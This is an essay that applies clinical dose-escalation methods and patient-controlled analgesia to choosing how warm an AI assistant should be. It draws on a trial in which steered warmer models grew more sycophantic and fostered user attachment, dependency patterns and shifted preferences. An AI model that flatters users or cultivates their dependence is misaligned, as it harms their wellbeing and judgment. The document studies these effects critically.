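The 297 people in the check that confirmed the straight-line rise rated conversations on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Their ratings of the model's clarity and coherence showed no significant trend. The researchers tried $\lambda$ at −1.5 and 1.5 but left those settings out of the main trials, partly because the model did worse there on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Between −1 and 1, most of its scores stayed within 2% to 5% of normal.

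They also simulated users who tried to talk the model out of its setting, for example by asking it to act more like a tool. Models given only a written instruction to be warm or cold shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But the researchers ran this test at −1.5 and 1.5, so the weaker settings in the trials may have been easier to override.

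Raising the warmth setting also made the model more sycophantic, with sycophancy scores rising from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. The trials therefore can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

In the main trial, about 400 people used each setting. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of the 2,028 who signed up reached the end. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

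### Liking less and wanting more

Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, but people sometimes keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

The table compares the two warmer settings with the two cooler ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

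| What people reported | Warmer minus cooler |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

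Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship peaked at the moderately warm setting, 0.5, as appeal did. Commercial models are not far below that setting. When the researchers had another model grade 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025, the median 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28.

In the first session, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the warmer models fell, and ratings of the cooler models rose by about as much. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after roughly two more weeks, though nobody has tested that.

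Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week increased in every group. It increased faster with the warmer models, by just under one extra point a week, although the evidence for this difference was borderline. People also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the warmer models.

Conversations with a warmer model improved people's mood slightly more at the time, but this benefit also shrank. After four weeks, the warmer and cooler groups didn't differ detectably in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.05 standard deviations.

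The researchers fitted two trend lines to each person's answers, one for liking and one for wanting. For 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency. This pattern was more common with the warmer models, with about one additional case for every 23 people who had a warmer model instead of a cooler one. That is roughly 25% of people against 21%, calculated from the reported odds. When people who discussed personal matters with a warmer model were compared with people who discussed policy with a cooler one, the difference was about one additional person in 11.

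### How much the measures can show

The decline in appeal is the best supported of these findings, because it is based on more than 37,000 ratings and people were randomly assigned to models.

The dependency pattern is much less certain. A person fits it if their line for wanting slopes up and their line for liking slopes down, however slightly. The line for wanting depends on at most four weekly answers to a single question, and the overall rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model and may have felt ordinary regret. Sadness rose in every group, so that alone doesn't explain why the pattern was more common with warmer models. The trend in liking might, because liking tended to fall with warmer models and rise with cooler ones. More people with warmer models would therefore have fitted the pattern even if wanting had grown equally in every group.

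"Liking less" also means liking less than at the start. In the last session, people still found the warmer models more engaging than the cooler ones.

Psychologists would also question whether these answers show attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found no proof of true attachment or addiction to social AI. In attachment theory, people want to stay close to the other party, turn to it in distress, use it as a secure base for exploring the world and suffer when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues asked directly about distress at separation, and their questions on reliance touch on whether people turn to the AI in distress. Addiction would require loss of control or continued use despite harm, and they measured neither in this trial. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*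 (Gausen, 2025) calls the patterns addiction-like, but the trial's measures don't support that description.

Most of the evidence on wanting is what people said about their feelings and intentions. The researchers paid participants to talk to the model on a fixed schedule, so usage doesn't measure how much they wanted it. The exception was a test at the end, when participants could leave or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model, and 44% stayed. The rate was highest at the moderately warm setting, but the warmer and cooler groups didn't differ clearly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

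The odds that people said goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. They recruited both groups from the same pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be fonder of AI.

The findings on health have the same problem. Neither trial had a group with no AI, so the randomized comparison shows only that a warm model was no better than a cold one. The nearest substitute is the group that had a single session. People who discussed policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than that group, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. The conversations might have caused this, or the groups might have differed in who signed up.

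The participants were also adults from the general population who talked for at most ten minutes a day. The results could be quite different for teenagers, people in crisis or anyone who talks to an assistant for hours.

### When a middle level carries the most risk

If a designer counts strong attachment to an assistant as an overshoot event, monotonicity would probably fail. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at the fourth of five settings, so the risk of overshoot would probably rise up to level 4 and then fall at level 5. This is an inference, because they compared average scores between fixed groups and did not escalate the setting or count overshoot events.

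An escalation trial would often handle this safely, though not by design, because the experimenter would climb to level 4, see too many events and move back down. The trial becomes dangerous if it gets past level 4 by luck. Suppose a BOIN trial with a target of 0.30 ends with these results for the top two levels.

| Level | People | Overshoot events | Observed rate | Rate after isotonic regression |
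|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 42% | 29% |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 29% |

Averaging the two rates makes level 4 appear to meet the target, although 42% of the people who tried it had an event. The experimenter would then select level 5 under BOIN's rule for ties. If the company let users turn the warmth down from there, it would offer them level 4, the riskiest level, as a safer choice.

The other designs share this weakness. With the continual reassessment method (CRM), good results at level 5 lower the estimated risk at level 4. M-SafeUCB treats every level below a safe one as safe.

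The lowest warmth setting may not be harmless either. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. A drug dose of zero means no drug, but people at the lowest warmth setting still have a conversation, and a cold one may hurt somebody who wanted comfort. An experimenter would need evidence that the lowest setting was safe before starting there.

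Whether harm rises steadily with intensity depends on which harm the experimenter measures. Sycophancy rose steadily with intensity, and so did people's belief that AI is actually conscious. An experimenter could therefore use an ordinary escalation design to limit sycophancy, but would need to check attachment separately at every level offered.

Clinical investigators sometimes know only part of the order of risk. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial with this problem. Investigators usually handle it by fitting a version of the CRM for each plausible order and giving more weight to the orders that match the results. An experimenter could use one order with level 5 as the riskiest and another with level 4 as the riskiest.

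However, small trials provide little evidence for choosing between orders. The results in the table are only about 2.5 times as likely under the best-fitting rates that fall from level 4 to level 5 as under the best-fitting rates that don't, even though they look like a clear reversal. Randomly assigning several hundred people to each level, as Kirk and colleagues did, removes the need to assume an order, but it makes sense only when a severe reaction at the top level is unlikely.

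### What a one-session test would have found

A trial with one conversation per person would probably have favoured the moderately warm setting, because that setting was the most appealing over the month and warmth had its largest advantage in the first session. Such a trial would not have produced the evidence against it, because attachment grew over weeks. In the second trial, a single session with a warmer model had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later.

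This is also an inference about a trial nobody ran. But Kirk and colleagues make the same argument about how companies train AI models. Developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when a warm model is most attractive, so they will tend to overestimate how much people will like it later.

To solve the problem, a longer trial would also need a lower target and far more people than any of the usual escalation designs use. If the experimenter counted the dependency pattern as an overshoot event but kept the target of 0.30, the average rates of 21% and 25% would both look acceptable. Reliably detecting the difference between them would take about 1,450 people in each group.

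### Giving partial weight to people still under observation

Watching everyone for longer also slows escalation. Ten cohorts, each followed for four weeks before the next one starts, would take 40 weeks. Cancer investigators face the same delay, and new patients keep arriving in the meantime. *Time-to-Event Model-Assisted Designs to Accelerate Phase I Clinical Trials* (Lin and Yuan, 2018) gives the example of a trial with cohorts of three, a 28-day observation period and two new patients a week. On average, five more patients arrive while the investigators wait for one cohort's results.

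In a *time-to-event design*, investigators can choose the next dose before every participant has finished the observation period. A participant counts in full as soon as they have an event. Until then, they count as a fraction, usually the share of their observation period that has passed.

Suppose an experimenter follows each user for four weeks. Three people at level 3 have finished, and three more have gone two weeks without a complaint. Together they count as

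$$3 + 3 \times 0.5 = 4.5 \text{ people}.$$

The fraction comes from the chance of having seen nothing yet. Let $p$ be the event rate over the whole period and $w$ the share of events that would have happened by now. A person without an event is either someone who will never have one, with probability $1-p$, or someone who will have one later, with probability $p(1-w)$. Adding these gives

$$(1-p) + p(1-w) = 1 - wp \approx (1-p)^w.$$

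The last expression is the chance that a fraction $w$ of a person has no event. The approximation is close. With $p = 0.30$ and $w = 0.5$, the two sides are 0.85 and 0.84. Lin and Yuan use it because it lets investigators keep a decision table written before the trial and enter 4.5 people instead of six.

They suggest comparing the adjusted rate with BOIN's usual boundaries, which are 0.236 and 0.359 for a target of 0.30. Suppose one of the first three people at level 3 complained and none of the next three has so far.

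| Share of the four weeks that the second three have completed | People counted | Adjusted rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.33 | Stay |
| A quarter | 3.75 | 0.27 | Stay |
| Half | 4.5 | 0.22 | Move up |
| All | 6 | 0.17 | Move up |

If one of the second three complains at the halfway point, that person immediately counts in full. The rate is then two events among an effective total of five people, or 0.40, and the next cohort moves down. Counting the two unfinished people as safe would have given two in six, or 0.33, and kept the next cohort at level 3.

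The time-to-event version of the CRM came first. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* explains that Cheung and Chappell proposed multiplying each predicted event rate by the person's weight. In the running example, the estimate for level 3 was 0.33 after two complaints from three people. If three more people get level 3 and have no complaints, the estimate falls to 0.30 when they are halfway through and 0.26 when they finish.

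Lin and Yuan illustrate the time this could save with a melanoma trial that had a three-month observation period. In the second cohort, one patient had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) while the other two were one third and one sixth of the way through observation. Those two together counted as half a person, so the next cohort got a lower dose. The investigators later returned to the second dose and selected it. The trial took 14 months, but would have taken about 31.5 if they had waited for every cohort to finish observation.

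In their simulations, the time-to-event designs were about as accurate as a CRM that waited for all the results, and finished about 22 months sooner. For safety, their version gives nobody a higher dose until at least two patients have completed the observation period at the current dose.

Investigators already use these designs. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* reports a kidney cancer trial that used the time-to-event version of BOIN with a nine-week observation period. Investigators in one of the trials described in *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy* started with 3+3 and switched to the time-to-event CRM to account for late side effects.

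A technology company would have to slow down to benefit. It could recruit a thousand users in an hour, but each would have a weight close to zero, so there would be nothing to base a decision on. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a rule for this in the time-to-event version of BOIN. With a target DLT rate of 0.20, for example, investigators stop enrolling if two or more of the first three patients at a dose still have results pending and none has had a DLT.

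The experimenter also needs an event that happens on a particular day, such as a complaint or a decision to stop using the assistant. The dependency pattern doesn't qualify because it is a trend over the whole month.

### If most harm comes near the end

Counting a person halfway through as half a person assumes that events are spread evenly over the observation period. Suppose everyone who finds the assistant too warm does so in the fourth week. Then two weeks without a complaint are no evidence that the level is safe, so the three unfinished people should count as zero, and the total is three people instead of 4.5. With one complaint, the experimenter should stay at level 3, but one who counted the unfinished people as halves would move up.

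Harm from an assistant could easily be delayed, since end-of-week sadness rose mainly in the last of the four weeks. An experimenter who expects late harm can give the early weeks less weight. In the head and neck cancer trial, investigators set a patient's weight at 60% after 8 weeks, 80% after 12 and 100% only after a year, with steady increases in between.

The chosen weights are hard to check. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reviewed 61 trials that used the time-to-event CRM. Investigators assumed evenly spread events in 33 of them. The reports of 35 trials didn't give the timing of the DLTs, and the rest usually had too few events to test the assumption.

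Chen and colleagues consider the even spread a reasonable default because their design performs well even when that assumption is wrong. Lin and Yuan also report good results with it, but half the events in their main simulations came in the second half of the period, as an even spread implies. An AI company could improve on this assumption by first following a few hundred people at a low level and recording when complaints arrive, though the timing might differ at a higher level.

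### Harm after the observation period

No choice of weights accounts for harm that occurs after the observation period ends, because a person who finishes the period without an event counts as one full person without harm.

Cancer researchers ran into the problem of delayed harm when they began testing drugs that act through the immune system. The usual 28-day observation period had suited chemotherapy. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites data from 576 melanoma patients who took one such drug, nivolumab. The median time until a side effect appeared ranged from 5 weeks for skin problems to 15 weeks for kidney problems, so observing patients for only 28 days would have missed most cases of either kind.

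Late harm misleads the experimenter in the same way as harm that people never complain about. If half the overshoot events in the running example happen after the experimenter stops watching, level 5 appears to match the target of 0.30 exactly, and a larger trial would only make the experimenter more confident in level 5.

The experimenter can extend the observation period but must end it eventually. Kirk and colleagues saw appeal fade and sadness grow over four weeks, but that was too short to show whether people who had used the warmer models later withdrew from friends, or whether their sadness passed within days. After choosing a level, a company could keep checking a random sample of users and lower the level if late harm appeared, but by then many people would already have received the original level.

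### When the experiment changes what people want

A time-to-event design also assumes that the quantity it estimates, such as a patient's threshold for toxicity, stays fixed, but a preference can change while the experimenter is measuring it.

Kirk and colleagues have direct evidence of this. People randomly assigned a warmer model were more likely at the end of the month to say they would seek AI companionship, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. They were also more inclined to see the model as a friend and to believe that AI is conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on either their intention to seek companionship or their belief that AI is conscious. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), by some of the same researchers, discusses this more generally. The AI Security Institute's summary describes a relationship in which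 users' preferences and perceptions "evolve through mutual influence".

So an experimenter who asks people after a month which level they want is partly measuring the effect of the level they were given. An adaptive system could make this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's favourite level moves three tenths of the way towards whatever level they have used for a month. They start out preferring level 2, and each month the software sets the level one above their current favourite. Their favourite is 2.3 after one month and 4.1 after seven. The software would have measured their preference correctly at each step while also causing it to change.

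Random assignment can reveal such a shift. The experimenter could ask everyone to rate the same sample conversations, ranging from reserved to effusive, before and after the trial. If preferences shifted towards warmer samples among people who had level 4 but not among people who had level 2, exposure caused the difference.

The experimenter would still have to decide which preference to satisfy. Someone might want a reserved assistant in January and, after a month with a warm one, want the warm one in February. The change could be like acquiring a taste for good coffee or becoming dependent on cigarettes, and the ratings would be the same in either case. Evidence about the person's health and friendships would help distinguish the two. So would asking people beforehand whether they would welcome the change, since a month with the warm assistant might also change their answer.

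## Can a level learned from a group suit an individual, and should people set their own?

Even if nobody's tastes changed, the level that suits a group could be wrong for most of the people in it. In the running example, level 3 is the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) because 30% of people find it too much, but the experimenter doesn't know which people those are.

If each person has a fixed limit, as O'Quigley and Zohar assume for drugs, the overshoot rates imply how many people have each limit.

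| Highest level a person can take without an overshoot event | Share of people |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 40% |

Level 3 is the exact limit for only 15% of people. It is too much for 30%, and the other 55% could take more. Some of that 55% would find level 3 too reserved, while others would be happy with it or prefer a lower level.

### Raising the level for one person

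The most direct way to find someone's limit is to keep raising the level for that person. Conventional phase I trials don't allow this, but Lau, Huynh and Johl (2009) based a trial on it, reported in *A Population-Based Clinical Trial of Irinotecan and Carboplatin*. They gave 50 people with advanced cancer a combination of the two drugs, with eight possible dose levels. Everyone started at level 3. Every three weeks, patients moved up one level if they had no serious side effects, and down one level if they had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT).

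Forty patients reached a DLT. The other ten left the trial before reaching one, and the researchers assumed that the next level would have caused one. The limits ranged from level 1 to level 8, and one patient could tolerate 3.5 times as much irinotecan as another. Patients with higher limits were not noticeably more likely to respond to the treatment.

A limit measured this way is also uncertain. In 1997, Simon, Freidlin and colleagues, in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology*, modelled the severity of a patient's side effects as

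$$\log(d + \alpha D) + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the current dose, $D$ is the total of all earlier doses, $b$ is the patient's own sensitivity and $\varepsilon$ is variation from one course of treatment to the next. If $\alpha$ is above zero, side effects build up, and a patient who has a DLT at level 6 may be reacting partly to the earlier doses. The researchers found substantial build-up in only three of the 20 trials they examined. With an assistant, $\alpha$ could even be negative. People might get used to warmth, so that a level they would have hated on the first day feels normal after six weeks of gradual increases.

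Simon and colleagues then simulated trials in which patients could move up between courses. These designs also began with one patient per dose instead of three, so the differences below have more than one cause.

| | Conventional design | Faster design, 40% dose steps | Faster design, doses doubled at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients needed | 39.9 | 24.4 | 20.7 |
| Patients with mild side effects at worst | 23.3 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
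| Patients with unacceptable side effects | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Share with unacceptable side effects | 5% | 12% | 21% |

The faster designs left far fewer patients on doses that were probably too weak to help, but each patient's risk of an unacceptable side effect was at least twice as high.

An assistant's users would face a similar trade-off. About 30% would have an overshoot event if the experimenter gave everyone level 3. If the experimenter instead started everyone at level 1 and raised each person's level until it was too much, 60% would have one, because only people who can take level 5 would avoid it. Afterwards, nearly everyone could settle at or below their own limit. Whether that is worth the extra overshoot events depends on how bad they are.

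### Borrowing from other people

Testing each person separately is slow, so most methods use other people's results as well. A simple version estimates a person's comfort at a level as

$$w \times \text{own average} + (1-w) \times \text{group average}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings the person has given, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one person's ratings from day to day, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true comfort across people. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1.5 points and $\tau$ is 0.75. The person's own ratings then get 20% of the weight after one rating, 50% after four and 80% after 16. A new user gets a sensible level without first trying all five.

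This works badly for people who are far from the group average. If someone's true comfort at level 3 is two points below that average, an estimate based on four ratings will typically be only one point below it.

An average can also hide a minority's preferences. Suppose 20% of users come from a culture where effusive strangers seem rude. Level 3 is too much for 70% of these users and 20% of everyone else. The overall rate is exactly 0.30, so the trial would correctly identify level 3 as the MTD, but most of the minority would dislike the product. A trial of 30 people would include only about six people from this minority.

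*A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) warns that pooling data across subgroups can select a dose that is best for nobody. If half of users were happiest at level 2 and half at level 4, a pooled analysis might well choose level 3. Analysing each subgroup alone avoids this but uses the data less efficiently.

Statisticians therefore look for ways to share results only as far as the subgroups resemble each other. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for bridging across patient subgroups* (2019) describes two simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the results of one could inform the other. When the two groups had different tolerances, the model quickly gave less weight to the conflicting evidence, and the trials ended with MTDs of 20 and 5 mg/kg.

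Allowing for differences between patients seems to do little harm when there are none. *Precision Dose-finding Cancer Clinical Trials in the Setting of Broadened Eligibility* (2023) tests a version of the continual reassessment method (CRM) that identifies patient characteristics linked to toxicity. In simulations, ignoring real differences was far worse than allowing for nonexistent ones, and the advantage was already clear with 30 patients. The method was less accurate for the rarer subgroup, but the dose it selected for them was still closer to their MTD than the majority's MTD was.

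### Predicting one person's dose

Lee and Ji (2025), in *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data*, go further and choose a dose for each patient. Their design relies on *exposure*, the total amount of drug in the blood over time. For a drug injected into a vein, they calculate it as $d/(Vk)$, where $d$ is the dose, $V$ is the volume the drug spreads through and $k$ is how quickly the body removes it. The probability of a DLT is then

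$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln \frac{d}{Vk}\right)}}.$$

In one of their scenarios, $\beta_0$ is −3 and $\beta_1$ is 1.5. The MTD for the group is the second of five doses, 30 units, at which about 29% of patients have a DLT. But at that dose, the formula gives a risk of 8% for a simulated patient with $V = 6.53$ and $k = 3.18$, and 74% for another with $V = 1.51$ and $k = 1.34$.

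In the trial's first stage, 21 patients get doses in cohorts, much as in the CRM, and investigators use the results to estimate $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. In the second stage, investigators measure or predict $V$ and $k$ for each of the last nine patients before treatment and give the dose whose predicted risk is closest to 30%. If the estimates were perfect, the first patient above would get 90 units. The second would get the lowest dose, 15 units, and still have a 50% risk.

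Cases like the second patient's probably explain the design's weakest result. In the simulations, most DLT rates in the second stage were below 30%, but at the lowest dose they ranged from 32% to 43%. The design had no lower dose for people who needed one. It did well at the highest dose. In one scenario, about half of the last nine patients got that dose and only 14% of them had a DLT, compared with the 39% that would have had one if investigators had given the dose to patients at random.

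Lee and Ji compared the first stage with the CRM, and the two were about equally accurate when an acceptable dose existed. They did not compare the second stage with any other method, and the simulated patients followed the same formula that the investigators used. When they added moderate errors to the predictions of $V$ and $k$, toxicity rose slightly.

An AI company has no equivalent of $V$ and $k$. It might try to use people's writing, or settings they have chosen elsewhere, to predict how much warmth they want, but it would first have to show that the predictions worked. It would also need a level lower than 1 for the 5% of people who find even level 1 too much.

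The company could also aim lower than each person's limit. In *Adaptive Design of Personalized Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, Delshad and Khademi (2022) look for the smallest dose that gives each type of patient 95% of the greatest benefit. They choose each patient's dose to reduce the remaining uncertainty about those doses. In the running example, the highest liking rate is 70%, so the target would be the lowest level that at least 66.5% of people like. Level 2 falls just short, at 65%. It would qualify if 90% of the greatest benefit were enough, and half as many people would find the assistant too warm.

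### CURATE.AI and the problem of stable patients

CURATE.AI is a dosing platform that ignores everyone except the patient. It is much simpler than its name suggests. According to *Artificial intelligence applications in oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy for colon cancer*, it reduces the findings of an earlier neural network study to a quadratic curve. For one drug at dose $c$, the curve is

$$\text{response} = x_0 + x_1 c + y c^2.$$

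The curve has three unknown numbers, so clinicians need the patient's responses to three different doses. Suppose a user rates warmth levels 1, 2 and 4 as 5, 7 and 6 out of 10. The quadratic through those points peaks at 2.7, so the user would get about level 3. If the second and third ratings had been 6 and 7 instead, the peak would move to 4.5. Fitting the curve takes all three ratings, so there are no extra ones to average out the noise.

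Clinicians add each new dose and response to the curve. *Personalized dose selection for the first Waldenström macroglobulinemia patient* explains that they also collect fresh data to redraw it if the patient's condition changes, for example after a relapse or an infection.

Sumner, Motani and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes*, tried CURATE.AI on outpatients in Singapore. They hoped to recruit 40 people but got 18, of whom 13 completed the study. Only three reached the stage where CURATE.AI recommended doses, mainly because the others' doses had barely changed. Their conditions were stable and their doctors were cautious, so their doses varied too little to fit a curve.

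Even for those three, the advice could depend on which data were used. For one man with high blood pressure, the recommendation based on home and clinic readings was 7.5 mg of amlodipine at every visit, which matched his doctor's choice. When the recommendation was based only on the average pressure calculated from clinic readings, it was 10 mg at three of the four visits.

An assistant would have the same difficulty with satisfied users. Someone who has always had level 2 and likes it provides no evidence about level 4. To fit a personal curve, the company would have to give that person levels they hadn't asked for, and the likely improvement might be too small to justify doing so.

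Better trial evidence comes from a related method for tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ. Khong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine*, randomly assigned 62 adults to this method or to usual care, in which clinicians chose the doses. Among the 56 analysed, blood levels were more than 2 ng/mL outside the target range on 24.2% of days with the method and 38.4% with usual care. Levels were outside the range by any amount on 71.7% and 77.3% of days respectively, which was not a clear difference.

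The researchers had planned to use a quadratic curve, but patients' bodies changed too quickly after surgery for three days of calibration. They used simple proportion instead:

$$\text{next dose} = \text{current dose} \times \frac{\text{target blood level}}{\text{current blood level}}.$$

A patient whose blood level reached 6 ng/mL on a 4 mg dose would get 6 mg to reach 9 ng/mL. The trial therefore supports frequent measurement and prompt adjustment, but provides little evidence about fitted curves. It also depended on a blood test and an agreed target range, neither of which is available to a company adjusting an AI system's warmth.

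### When patients hold the button

*AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact* suggests that stable patients might eventually use the platform to manage their own dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with clinicians as backup. Hospitals already let patients control their own pain relief.

In *patient-controlled analgesia*, the patient presses a button to get a small dose of a painkiller, usually an opioid. Further presses then have no effect for a set time, called the *lockout interval*, and a cap limits the total dose over several hours. Suppose each press delivers 1 mg of morphine, the lockout interval is ten minutes and the cap is 20 mg in four hours. A patient who pressed at every opportunity would get 6 mg an hour and reach the cap after just over three hours. Clinicians choose the limits, and the patient finds a suitable dose within them.

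The patient's own drowsiness is another safeguard, because someone who has had too much opioid tends to fall asleep and stop pressing the button. This fails when somebody else presses the button. A relative who wants to spare a sleeping patient pain can keep the doses coming, and too much opioid can stop a person's breathing.

The evidence that self-dosing relieves pain better is mixed:

- *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* cites a systematic review that found it an effective alternative to other ways of giving painkillers after surgery, though the quality of the evidence varied.
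- Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, combined nine randomised trials with 726 patients and found little or no difference from oral opioids in pain at rest.
- *The Effectiveness of Patient-Controlled Analgesia in Orthopedic Joint Replacements* reports less pain in some studies and no significant difference in others.

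Patients who control their own dose may need less of the drug. Foss and Lynch (2018), in *Patient-controlled analgesia versus continuous opioid infusion*, cite earlier studies of patients with painful mouth sores after a stem cell transplant. Those who controlled their own doses used less opioid than those on a continuous drip, and their pain scores were no lower. The intensive care review also describes a randomised trial in which patients who dosed themselves had less opioid exposure than patients whose nurses controlled the dose. However, the two groups received different opioids, so patient control may not explain the difference.

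How much people take is a poor measure of how well they are doing. *Perioperative Factors Associated with 48-Hour Postoperative Oxycodone Requirement After Gastrointestinal Surgery* compares heavier and lighter users of self-dosed oxycodone. The heavier users reported more pain, even though they took a median of 42 mg over 48 hours and the lighter users took 31 mg. Nausea, drowsiness and itching didn't differ significantly between the groups. The heavier users probably took more because they hurt more. Similarly, someone who sets an assistant's warmth to the maximum may be lonelier than other users, and the setting alone wouldn't show that the warmth was helping.

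### Should users set the warmth themselves?

The best argument for user control is that no single level suits everybody, as the table of limits at the start of this section shows. A person can often find a comfortable level faster than an algorithm can infer it. People can also feel side effects that an instrument misses, as the two brain stimulation patients described earlier probably did. User control also spares people who are already content from experiments they don't need.

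ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm give users some of this freedom, but they differ from a painkiller button in two ways that matter for safety. A warmth setting stays on until the user changes it, while a patient has to keep asking for morphine because each dose wears off. Too much morphine also makes a patient stop pressing the button, but too much warmth may not stop a user from choosing more.

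People may also choose a level that harms them later. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a user who picked the most appealing setting on the first day could not have known that attachment would also peak at that setting. Patient-controlled analgesia works best for patients who are awake, cooperative and stable. Similarly, a person in a crisis may not be a good judge of how warm an assistant should be.

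A company could borrow the pump's limits. It could use a group trial to set the maximum warmth, make users wait a few days between increases, and return very warm settings to a moderate level after a month unless the user renews them. Users should never have to wait to turn the warmth down. These limits are inferred from medicine, and someone would need to test whether they help people or just annoy them.

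The company should also avoid raising the level on the user's behalf. If software raises the warmth because a user keeps chatting, the user has not asked for more, and the case starts to resemble the relative at the bedside who presses the button for the patient.

None of this helps people who never open the settings menu. There seem to be no published figures on how many people change an assistant's warmth, but most users probably keep the default. Suppose the default is level 3, 30% of users find it too warm, and half of those turn it down. The other half, 15% of all users, keep an assistant that is too warm for them. With a default of level 2, that figure falls to 7.5%, and anyone who wants more warmth can ask for it.

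A patient-controlled pain pump usually gives no drug until the patient presses the button, which would suggest an even lower default. But a very cold assistant may hurt people too, as the goodbyes in Kirk and colleagues' experiment suggested. An assistant's default should probably be low but not the lowest available, and the company would still need a group trial to find it.

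## What protects participants in a dose-finding trial, and do AI experiments on users have it?

An escalation rule can react only after someone has been harmed. Clinical investigators therefore add other protections: a justified starting dose, limits on step size, delays between participants, stopping rules, independent monitoring, ethics review and informed consent. Most of the current European rules follow from two trials that seriously harmed healthy volunteers, in London in 2006 and in Rennes in 2016.

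### TGN1412: six men in an hour

TGN1412 was an antibody that activates T cells, a type of immune cell. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in its first trial in people, at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight and two received salt water. Staff started the infusions ten minutes apart.

The doctors who treated the men describe the results in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). Five men developed severe headaches, typically about an hour after their infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. The drug had set off a cytokine storm, a sudden release of proteins that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support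 for 8 and 16 days.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the sixth man got the drug an hour after the first. Symptoms took about that long to appear, so staff couldn't see how one man reacted before dosing the others. A two-hour gap would probably have spared five of the men. The volunteers' information sheet mentioned staggered dosing, but only "for practical reasons".

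If each person has a probability $p$ of a serious reaction, dosing six people together injures $6p$ of them on average. Dosing them one at a time and stopping after the first reaction injures $1-(1-p)^6$ on average.

| Chance of a serious reaction | Average injuries if six people are dosed together | Average injuries if dosing stops after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0.9 |
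| 1% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Staggering therefore helps a great deal when a reaction is common and hardly at all when it is rare.

The trial had passed regulatory and ethics review. The ethics committee asked about the high payment to volunteers and found the information sheet too technical, but it didn't question a plan to dose eight people within two hours. Everyone knew a cytokine storm was possible. An immunologist, in a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, called the risk low, and the regulator's medical assessor didn't question the plans for dealing with such a storm.

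The starting dose also relied on weak evidence. In rodents, the antibody seemed to act mainly on a small group of T cells that restrain the immune system, although most T cells carry its target. The Royal Statistical Society suspects that the root cause was a failure to investigate this mismatch. It recommends testing such drugs on human cells before calculating a first dose, because scaling down a dose from animal studies may not be enough.

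It also found no sign that anyone had told the volunteers that only two of the eight would get a placebo. It proposes a standard for consent called "open protocol, hidden allocation", in which participants can see the whole design but not who gets the drug. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British government expert group recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person and then waiting.

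### BIA 10-2474: no warning from the lower doses

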